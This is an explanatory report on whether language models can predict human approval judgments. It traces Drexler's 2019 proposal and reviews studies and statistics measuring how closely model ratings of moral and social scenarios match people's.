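# Language models as evidence that machines can predict human approval

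## What did Drexler claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. Much of the text the models learn from, including news reports, novels, court rulings and arguments on social media, shows people reacting to what others do. A model that predicts such text well might therefore also predict the reactions, such as whether people would find an action acceptable, a remark appropriate or an essay good. In this report, an approval judgment is a verdict of this kind, and an approval predictor is any model whose output someone uses to forecast such verdicts.

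AI safety researchers have a practical reason to want an approval predictor, because a machine that pursues a goal literally can do things nobody would accept. In an essay for Edge, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, retells the best-known example, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips starts turning all the matter it can reach in the universe into them. Russell writes that however well such a machine plans, its decisions are "still just plain dumb". With an approval predictor, the machine could check whether people would be likely to approve of its plans.

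Eric Drexler, an engineer earlier known for his work on nanotechnology, argued for building a machine that predicts human approval while he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people should expect advanced AI to be a growing range of services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single agent with its own goals. He expected predicting human approval to be one of the useful things this technology could do. In 2023 he wrote that language models were already doing it.

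### The 2019 proposal

Section 22 of Drexler's report starts from Russell's remark that machines can learn what people value by reading as well as by watching, because nearly everything ever written concerns people doing things and "other people having opinions about it". Russell had made much the same point in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, where he described books, films and the web as a record of human actions and attitudes to them: "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

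The attitudes matter most because a written opinion about an action states the writer's judgment directly, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. Russell was then working on inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a person's goals from what they do. For example, a household robot that sees its owner grind coffee every morning would conclude that coffee matters to the owner. But people often do things they think they shouldn't, and Russell conceded in Edge that humans are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed".

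Drexler listed sources of training data for predicting human approval: news, history, novels, science fiction, advice columns, sitcoms, films, tweets, CCTV footage, legal codes, court records and moral philosophy. He wrote that text and video together reflect millions of person-years of actions, events and human responses. The imaginary events are useful because a machine may propose things that nobody has ever done. To cover cases missing from these sources, Drexler suggested a crowd-sourced challenge to "fool the AI". Participants would invent difficult situations and look for ones where the model predicted the wrong reaction, which would give it new examples to train on.

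Drexler (2018) gave the more concrete description of the predictor's output in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk that shares its title with the later report. Given a description of a situation or an action, the model would predict whether people would care about it and, if so, whether they would widely agree that it was good, widely agree that it was bad, or be split. Drexler called this an oracle, a system that answers questions but takes no actions. A separate planning system could consult it before acting. He thought advanced AI was very unlikely to arrive without such a resource, if only because advertisers and political campaigns badly want to know what people will like.

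The 2019 report describes several uses for the predictor. It could supply commonsense defaults, so that nobody has to spell out every obvious requirement of a task. It could constrain both long-term plans and immediate actions by ruling out options that people would predictably reject. It could also give a starting estimate, or prior, to systems that learn from human feedback. Drexler had in mind Paul Christiano's proposed approval-directed agent, which picks whichever action its human overseer would rate most highly. An overseer can rate only a limited number of actions. If the overseer objects to a household robot reading a letter, a general model of approval could help the robot apply that objection to emails and diaries. Drexler saw a further use in Stuart Armstrong's work on low-impact AI, which tries to minimise significant side effects. Such a system needs some notion of which effects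 are significant, and it could get one from a model of what people approve and disapprove of.

### The limits he set

Drexler qualified these claims by distinguishing between forecasting approval of an event and forecasting the event itself. Suppose a planner proposes a pesticide that will raise crop yields but kill the region's bees. If the description mentions both effects, a good approval predictor will forecast outrage. If it mentions only the yields, the predictor will forecast approval, and that forecast will be correct for the description even though the bees will die. Drexler acknowledged that models of approval may miss unintended consequences that nobody could foresee, while working well on the intended consequences of a misguided or perverse plan.

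He also expected the difficulty to vary enormously from task to task. Criteria for approval might be "relatively straightforward" for self-driving cars and "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. In those broad tasks, the classic problems of aligning AI with human values return. Drexler thought a predictor could still substantially reduce some of them, such as perverse instantiation, where a system satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way that the people who set it would hate. But any model for broad use would have to account for the diversity of human preferences, and for people's approval and disapproval of one another's preferences. When Quanta Magazine asked Russell about differences in values, he suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but added that this might be difficult.

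Section 23 of Drexler's report contains a more modest requirement, perhaps the most practical one. Drexler argued that even a model that predicts approval unreliably should be more reliable at predicting concern, meaning whether people would care. Suppose a gardening robot is about to fell a tree on the boundary between two properties. Its model may be unable to predict whether the neighbours would mind losing this tree, but it can still predict that neighbours tend to have views about felling boundary trees. When the model predicts concern but is uncertain about approval, the system would stop and ask a person. This would happen fairly rarely, so the system wouldn't pester people over trivia.

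In his discussion of design work, Drexler also warned that systems that deliver what people think they want can still do harm. He compared them with news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. Even a perfect prediction of approval would not show whether people were right to approve.

In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. OpenAI had published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after the report appeared, and he acknowledged that the technology had since gone in directions he hadn't anticipated. On section 22 he commented, "This has happened". He wrote that language models provide models of human approval, which people can improve and apply. He observed that most AI nightmares involve felonies, and wrote that an AI system that at least tries to serve humans could consult such a model and conclude that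 it should not maximise paperclips or make people happy through forced brain surgery.

Drexler offered no measurements, and his examples are very easy. Nearly everyone objects to compulsory neurosurgery, for instance. A model that gets such cases right has handled only the easy end of the range he described in 2019. He placed the hard cases at the other end, where effects are broad and people disagree.

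### Three claims in one

"This has happened" could mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Models predict the average verdict on an action, an event or a piece of work.
- Models predict the verdicts of particular groups and particular people.
- Models predict verdicts well enough to guide or limit what an AI system does.

Researchers have tested the claim about averages far more than the others. They usually test how well a model predicts the average of many people's ratings of an item. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios.

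A model that predicts a group's average answer well may still predict individual answers poorly. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on an international survey about family and gender roles. When the model forecast the average answer in each of 32 countries, its forecasts correlated with the real averages at 0.50 (on a scale where 1 is perfect). The researchers then gave it the sex, age, country, education, job status, religion and type of neighbourhood of individual respondents and had it answer as each person would. Those answers correlated with the real ones at 0.28. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because averaging cancels out individual differences that no demographic profile could reveal. Still, a system that serves one person, or has to avoid wronging a minority, needs to predict individual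 answers.

How accurately a system must predict approval depends on how it uses the predictions. To rank ten options, a planner needs only their correct order. To veto unacceptable plans, it also needs to predict the level of approval accurately, especially near the cutoff. Drexler's idea of asking for advice requires a system to recognize when its predictions are unreliable, and Dillion and colleagues found mixed evidence that language models can do this. They had three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5 from August 2025, rate moral scenarios and estimate both how much people would disagree and how confident the model was in its own rating. The models predicted human disagreement relatively well, but their estimates of their own error were poorly calibrated. A system built on them could therefore often tell when people would be divided, but would have a much weaker signal for cases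 where people agree and the model's prediction is wrong. These results don't cover what happens when a system searches for the highest-scoring option, which tests a predictor differently than a fixed list of questions.

The wording of the question complicates all three tests. Drexler described a forecast of what people will think. Many researchers instead ask the model for its own judgment (an own-verdict prompt) and compare the answer with human ratings. With a prediction prompt, they would ask it how a stated group of people would judge. The two answers can differ. For example, a chatbot trained to be cautious might condemn a white lie but correctly predict that most people would forgive it. A poor match between a model's own verdicts and human ratings is therefore weak evidence that the model can't make the forecast.

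### Reading the scores

Most of the evidence consists of a few statistics, each of which can mislead. Suppose people rate five actions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), and a model predicts the average rating for each action.

| Action | Average human rating | Prediction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 1 |
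| E | 7 | 9 | 2 |

Correlation, written r, measures how closely predictions rise and fall with human ratings, regardless of their absolute levels. It runs from −1 to 1. The calculation uses each human rating's distance from the human average (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and each prediction's distance from the average prediction (−4, −2, 0, 2, 4). Multiplying these pair by pair and adding the products gives 20. Dividing by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, √(10 × 40) = 20, gives a perfect correlation of 1.

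The mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and rating, is 1.2 points. This error matters when someone sets a threshold. A rule that flags every action below 3.5 should flag only A, but it also flags B when applied to these predictions.

Anyone with a few human ratings could correct this predictor by halving each prediction's distance from 5. A model that outputs 5 for everything also has a mean absolute error of 1.2, but no rescaling could correct it because it gives A and E the same score.

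Two OpenAI models have behaved much like the stretched predictor. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes work led by Matthew Grizzard, who compared how text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, both now old, rated 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human ones but clearly differed from them in 52 situations. The models rated bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral actions as better. The model with the highest correlation doesn't always have the smallest error. On 144 moral scenarios rated from −4 to 4, Dillion and colleagues found the highest correlation for GPT-5, at 0.97, but the smallest error for Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model. GPT-5's mean squared error was 1.00, or a typical miss of about one point, while Qwen's was 0.57, or about three quarters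 of a point.

High correlations are also easier to get when the items are far apart. If people rate three bad actions 1, 2 and 3, and three good ones 7, 8 and 9, a model that outputs 2 for anything bad and 8 for anything good reaches a correlation of 0.96 without distinguishing between the bad actions at all. A model can therefore score well by crude sorting when the scenarios run from cruelty to heroism, but the disputes people actually have tend to involve actions that are closer together.

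When people give labels instead of ratings, the obvious score is the percentage of matches. It flatters a lazy predictor. If 90 of 100 actions are acceptable, a model that outputs "acceptable" every time agrees with people on 90% of them and misses every single action that a safety check exists to catch. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

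kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the lazy model, chance agreement is 90%, so kappa is 0. A model that flags ten actions and is right about five of them also agrees with people on 90 of the 100. Its chance agreement is lower, at 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so its kappa is 0.44. A perfect match would give 1.

A perfect kappa of 1 is also not always possible, because people disagree. If opinion on every action splits 70 to 30, a model predicting individual votes can be right at most 70% of the time, by always choosing the majority view. If the majority approves of half the actions and disapproves of the rest, even a model with complete knowledge of public opinion would get a kappa of only 0.4. The human ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given how much people disagree.

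Researchers estimate the ceiling from how well people's judgments predict one another's. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), ten participants saw the same pairs of sentences and chose one sentence from each pair. The researchers predicted each person's choices from the majority vote of the other nine to get a lower estimate of the ceiling, then included the person's own vote to get an upper estimate.

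The highest correlation a model can reach with average ratings, its ceiling, depends on how many people rated each item, because an average of only a few ratings contains a lot of unpredictable noise. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) collected ratings of how safe the places in images seemed, and reports a ceiling of 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The standard formula reproduces this increase. The square of the single-rating ceiling is the reliability of one rating, ρ, which is about 0.134 here. The average of k ratings then has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), and the ceiling is the square root of that, or about 0.78 for ten ratings.

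There is a second human yardstick, and people easily confuse it with the ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both. One comes from correlating each rater with the average of the others, and a model that reaches it does as well as a typical individual. The other is the score of an ideal model that recovers the true average exactly. (For that ideal score its authors use the reliability itself. Standard theory takes the square root, so their bar is somewhat lower than it could be.)

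A model can predict about as well as one human rater and still fall far below the ceiling. In the perceived-safety study, which had about seven ratings per image, the ceiling was 0.737 and the model reached 0.262, roughly a third of that. If raters' errors are independent, a single new rating should correlate with the existing average at about 0.366 × 0.737, or 0.27, which is hardly better than the model.

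Absolute error has a floor for the same reason. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their 727 American participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points on the nine-point scale. A model with an error of that size would predict one half's ratings as well as the other half's ratings do. GPT-5's squared error implies errors several times larger.

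## How does a language model come to predict approval, and how much human data does it take?

Developers can get a language model to predict approval in three ways. They can ask it for a rating, relying on what it learned from ordinary text. They can also train it further, either on actions that people have labelled as right or wrong or on people's choices between two pieces of work. Asking takes almost no human ratings, while training has taken from a few thousand judgments to hundreds of millions.

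### Learning from text alone

During its initial training, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a prediction of what comes next. The training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Suppose a news story describes a landlord who cut off a family's heating in January, and the next sentence starts with "Neighbours were". "Furious" is far more likely to follow than "delighted", and the model learns to predict it without anyone labelling the landlord's action as wrong.

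The simplest way to get a verdict from a language model is to have it finish a sentence. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 open models openings such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". They added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtracted the probabilities of 14 disapproving ones. The wording of the opening matters a lot. Without "morally", a small Llama model put only 2 to 16% of its probability on evaluative words, because the sentence could continue in so many other ways. That rose to between 31 and 63% when the researchers first gave it two examples, one about a sunny day being good and one about a flat tire being bad.

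Most studies need a number, so the prompt asks for a rating, say from 1 to 5, and the researcher looks at the probability of each digit as the next token:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Rating × probability | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.25 |

The bottom row adds up to 3.7, the expected rating. If the model wrote only its most likely answer, it would write 4. If the probabilities for another action are 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35, the most likely answer is again 4, but the expected rating is 4.1. The probabilities therefore show that the model rates the second action higher, even though its written answer would be the same for both.

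*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and three smaller models, all from 2024, could pick the better of two chatbot answers. Using the expected rating beat using the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B, the most likely ratings tied on 35% of the pairs in one benchmark, and comparing the expected ratings in those ties identified the right answer 69% of the time. Asking a model to reason in writing before it gave a score often made the results worse, because by the end of its reasoning it had usually settled on one number, narrowing the spread of probabilities.

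*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes two other ways to get a rating from a model. One uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score, and the other trains a simple formula on the model's internal activity. The choice of method can affect a study's results. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) reports correlations between written and expected ratings from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question.

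Base models, which have had only the initial training, are better evidence of what text alone can teach than chatbots, which have also gone through post-training with a lot of human feedback. Liga and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. In each model, they measured how strongly every attention head, a component that passes information from earlier words to later ones, affected the moral answer. The pattern across heads was much the same before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Post-training seems mostly to reuse mechanisms that the model had already learned from text.

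### Asking for a verdict or for a forecast

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) asked models for their own verdicts, giving them the same instructions as the human participants, which were to rate how ethical each behaviour is from −4 to 4. The prompt also included a few scenarios with ratings attached, and the researchers repeated each query ten times to even out random variation. The prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tells the model to act as an "impartial moral evaluator" and asks whether someone's behaviour is acceptable. A prediction prompt would instead ask, for example, what average rating 500 British adults would give the same behaviour.

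A model can forecast a verdict that it doesn't itself give because it learned from many writers who disagree with one another. To guess the next word of a sermon, it has to use different expectations than for a gossip column. In effect it learns a conditional probability:

P(verdict | action, judge)

A user can ask a language model to predict how a named person or group would judge an act, or can address the model as "you" and ask for its own verdict. Post-training has shaped how the assistant answers the second kind of question. It can change the assistant's verdicts while leaving its predictions of other people's judgments largely intact, so a chatbot can condemn a white lie and still predict that most people would forgive it.

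*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Each model was asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. Every model nearly always answered that reporting was right. Their forecasts of what people do were much lower and fell as the relationship got closer. In one case, o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary but that people don't, citing loyalty. The models' own decisions stayed close to what they had called right. The experiment concerns what people do rather than what they approve of, and it doesn't establish that the forecasts were accurate. But it does show that asking these models only for their own decisions would have revealed little about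 their forecasts of other people's.

### Training on labelled judgments

Before general-purpose chatbots were good enough to ask for moral judgments, researchers trained models specifically on moral labels. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the best-known collection, ETHICS, in 2020. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. A typical example of everyday morality is a short first-person account of something the narrator did, with a label for whether it was clearly wrong. For each account, the model outputs a probability that the action was wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the gap between that probability and the label. Researchers then test the model on accounts it hasn't seen.

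Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, used the same approach on a larger scale. Its builders combined part of ETHICS with several other collections into 1.7 million judgments. Users could type in an action and get a short verdict, such as that it was rude or okay.

As general models improved, most researchers began prompting them instead of training specialized ones. ETHICS is now used mainly as a test. Researchers who still train on human judgments have turned to much larger records of what people do. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B, learned from over ten million choices that people made in psychology experiments. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts. People had already made these judgments in their work or leisure, for example by accepting papers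 to a conference, adopting code into a project or upvoting stories.

Their results suggest that training might still be worthwhile because some of what a community likes is hard to describe in a prompt, however long. They compared an 8-billion-parameter model trained directly on the texts and outcomes with written criteria that language models had derived from the same data. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. On upvotes for short stories on Reddit, the written criteria reached about 0.67. The trained model reached 0.79, or roughly 0.73 after the researchers corrected for clues unrelated to a story's merit. Across their tasks, the trained model's advantage was largest for votes by whole communities and smallest for picks by experts.

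### Training on choices

Companies that post-train chatbots often collect choices instead of labels: a person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Developers use these choices to train a preference model. They usually start from an ordinary language model and replace its last layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the score r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a prediction:

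P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 2.4 and answer B scores 1.4. The gap is 1, and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. The training loss, which measures how badly the prediction went, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(the person's choice)

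The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

A preference model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. The model can therefore rank two plans without indicating whether people would accept either one, and anyone who wants to use it to veto plans has to work out the cutoff from separate human ratings. It also forecasts the choices of whoever supplied its training data, so users can't choose whose approval it predicts.

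When people disagree, even the best possible prediction has some loss. If 73% of people prefer A, the lowest possible average loss is 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31, or 0.58. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69, so knowing the exact split lowers the loss by only 0.11. An overconfident model can do worse than one that always predicts 50%, even if it ranks A first. With a gap of 3, it predicts a 95% preference for A, and its average loss for the same people is about 0.86.

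### Testing the claim about abundant data

Drexler expected the public record of human reactions to supply plenty of training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Fudan University tested something close to this in *WorldPM*, using votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they drew two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the resulting 15 million pairs.

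They had first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each and testing how well it predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The StackExchange model was right 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did as well as the one trained on the whole network, at 62.9%, so votes on mathematics seem to carry some information about what people like in a chatbot.

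The full training runs gave three quite different results:

| What the test required | Test sets | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting false, off-topic or incomplete answers that look good | 3 | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Recognizing correct answers in coding, maths, science and following instructions | 6 | The 1.5B model improved on none, the 7B model slightly on two, the 72B model on all |
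| Matching subjective preferences | 3 | No improvement at any size, and sometimes a higher loss |

The three subjective tests come closest to Drexler's idea of approval, although none of them concerns the approval of actions. One used Chatbot Arena votes, and another used trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels for the third, so that test isn't directly about human approval.

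### Why the subjective scores stayed flat

The human ceiling on predicting Chatbot Arena votes must be some way above what the WorldPM models reached. After further training on 800,000 other comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted 68.9% of the votes correctly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.6% and 77.3% for two preference models with only 8 billion parameters. The comparison isn't exact, because the WorldPM figure includes an adjustment for style and Liu and colleagues trained on data from over 40 public sources, some of which may resemble the test votes. Even so, a gap of eight points would be unlikely if the ceiling were 69%.

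Wang, Lin and colleagues put more weight on style. Early in training, their model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer and only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. It had learned that voters usually prefer longer answers. With more data it got better at predicting the exceptions and relied less on length, while the Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 continued to favor longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold type, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on the GPT-4 labels. More training data still didn't help, though, and the adjustment made hardly any difference to the results on HelpSteer2. So style may explain why larger models hadn't done better, but not why more votes didn't help. Overconfidence doesn't explain that either, because the same analysis rescaled the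 score gaps to fit the human choices as well as possible.

The forum voters and the test judges may have wanted different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found an extreme case of this. Models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters rated 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had also rated. As the models grew, their correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but their correlation with the crowdworkers never got above 0.05. The crowdworkers agreed with one another quite well (one worker's ratings correlated with the average of the rest at 0.62), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. The experts predicted the crowd no better than the largest model did. The crowd's ratings depended partly on which article a summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it, and Narayanan couldn't tell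 why.

The quality of the data also matters. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their training data, the model did not improve. It kept improving with checked pairs, and about 290,000 of these were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The size of the gain depended heavily on how people checked the pairs. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI tools. Much of that average measures correctness, however, so it shows less about matters of taste.

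*Beyond Correctness* (2025) suggests that a model's design affects how well it predicts approval. It tested models on pairs of creative texts that differ in appeal but not in objective quality. Standard preference models got 52.7% right, barely better than guessing, and those with 27 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 billion. Preference models that reason in writing before they choose got 81.8%. By contrast, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that written reasoning tends to hurt performance, but they used general models that had not been trained to reason about preferences. Design can't be the whole explanation, because Spangher and colleagues' model predicted story votes much better than chance without any written reasoning, after learning from votes by the same community.

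This evidence suggests that millions of votes from one community are a poor substitute for a smaller number from the people whose approval is in question, not that taste is unpredictable. The forum votes were still a useful starting point, much like the general model of approval that Drexler had proposed as a prior. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2. It predicted 64.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, or 66.7% when they had first trained it on the forum votes.

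### Moral approval and other kinds of good

Features other than length can also affect a judgment of quality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models keep moral goodness apart from good grammar and high prices. They wrote sentences about good and bad deeds, added grammatical errors to some, and placed cheap or expensive objects in the background of others, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated. The models' moral ratings closely matched the human ones, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99, and were barely affected by grammar or price.

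Morality also affected some models' ratings of other qualities. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. A sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water projects got 9.29. The closed models that Cho and colleagues tested kept grammar separate from morality, but morality affected some of their price estimates. GPT-5.4 nano's estimates correlated at 0.61 with real prices and at 0.46 with how moral people found the deed in the sentence. Cho and colleagues then located the direction in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity that separates good deeds from bad ones, and reversed it while the model was estimating prices. The correlation with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. They found the same overlap in base models, so post-training can't be its only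 source. A model that grades essays could similarly mark down a good essay because its subject is ugly. A developer could check for this by varying the subject while keeping the quality the same.

Liga and colleagues looked for the parts of the models that produce such verdicts. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, greeting or avoiding the host of a party, and verifying or trusting a surprising statistic. They gave each model the worse version, copied in the output of one attention head from the better version, and measured how far the verdict moved. In each model they had already picked out ten heads that mattered for moral answers. These heads mattered about as much for manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other pairs, with a margin of error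 from 0.92 to 1.07. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, switching off the ten heads removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable actions, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

The models distinguish between kinds of norm. When Liga and colleagues asked them which kind a phrase involved, their answers matched the human annotators' 81 to 92% of the time. But this information contributes little to the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers interfered with the internal activity that marks a case as moral, and in seven of them this weakened the moral verdicts by only 2 to 11%. These models use largely the same components to judge a theft as they do to judge a rude remark.

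## How closely do models match average moral and social judgments?

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings with those of human raters on 464 moral scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car, and the scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95.

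The researchers had doubted that a language model could match average human judgments. They gave GPT-3.5 only 16 rated examples and checked that it hadn't memorised the scenarios. It did better than Delphi, which had been trained on 1.7 million labelled judgments. For one of the five collections of scenarios, they also compared GPT-3.5's ratings with those of men, women and different age groups separately, and every correlation was above 0.93.

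They still called the finding "just one anecdote" and suggested why moral scenarios might be unusually easy for a model. People's ratings depend heavily on whether an act is intentional, whether it causes harm and whether the victim is vulnerable, and a model can pick up all of that from the wording. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The scenarios also ranged from cruelty to rescue, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

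### Everyday behaviour

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary manners. They paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting, reading and belching, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. The human ratings came from 555 Americans, who each rated 50 of the scenarios in January 2023 on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

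The researchers prompted each model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the behaviour, and to predict their average rating to two decimal places. They asked five times about each scenario and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three other models that August.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants with a larger error | The same, with predictions rounded to whole numbers |
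|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The predictions accounted for between 82% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 91% (GPT-5) of the variation in average human ratings. These percentages are R², the square of the correlation, so the correlations were about 0.91 to 0.95.

GPT-5 had the highest correlation because it was better at placing the scenarios relative to one another, but its predicted ratings were further off than GPT-4.5's. A linear correction, which rescales all the predictions and then shifts them up or down, would remove part of this error. After the best linear correction, the root-mean-square error is proportional to √(1 − R²), which is 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.33 for GPT-4.5. GPT-5's remaining error would therefore be about a tenth smaller.

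Strimling and colleagues show that language models can predict Americans' average judgments on hundreds of small questions of manners. They also conclude that a model can learn social norms from text alone, but the models they tested had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't isolate what the models learned from text alone.

### How many people is a model worth?

GPT-4.5's average error of 0.68 points was smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. The result held when the researchers compared each person with the model on only the scenarios that person had rated. It is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants were giving their own ratings, not trying to predict the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with phone calls on a bus might rate them an 8 and count as inaccurate, even if they know that other passengers object.

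Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ. They defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, rather than a personal taste. They propose that future studies also ask people to predict the average. That would be a fairer comparison, and people might do much better in it.

Another way to judge the model is to ask how large a group of people would have to be for its average rating to predict as well. The published figures allow a rough estimate. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the median standard error was 0.32 points. The standard error measures how much an average would vary from one sample of raters to the next. It equals the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters, so:

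standard deviation of individual ratings ≈ 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0 points

average miss of one person ≈ 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 points

average miss of a group of k people ≈ 1.6 / √k

The 0.8 is the average distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Setting the last line equal to 0.68 gives k = (1.6 / 0.68)², or about 5.5, so the mean of roughly six people would match GPT-4.5. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would match the mean of four or five people, GPT-5 about four, and Claude Sonnet 4 three or four.

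The estimate assumes that ratings roughly follow a bell curve, that the scenario with the median standard error is typical, and that the people in the group are drawn independently from the same population. It also treats the 40-person average as exact. Allowing for noise in that average raises the estimate for GPT-4.5 to between six and seven. The figure of 40 is also somewhat uncertain, because 555 people rating 50 scenarios each would have supplied 50 ratings per scenario. With 50, the estimate is seven.

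GPT-4.5 also falls well short of the highest accuracy these human ratings allow. Perfect predictions of how Americans as a whole would rate each scenario would still miss these 40-person averages by about 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.26 points.

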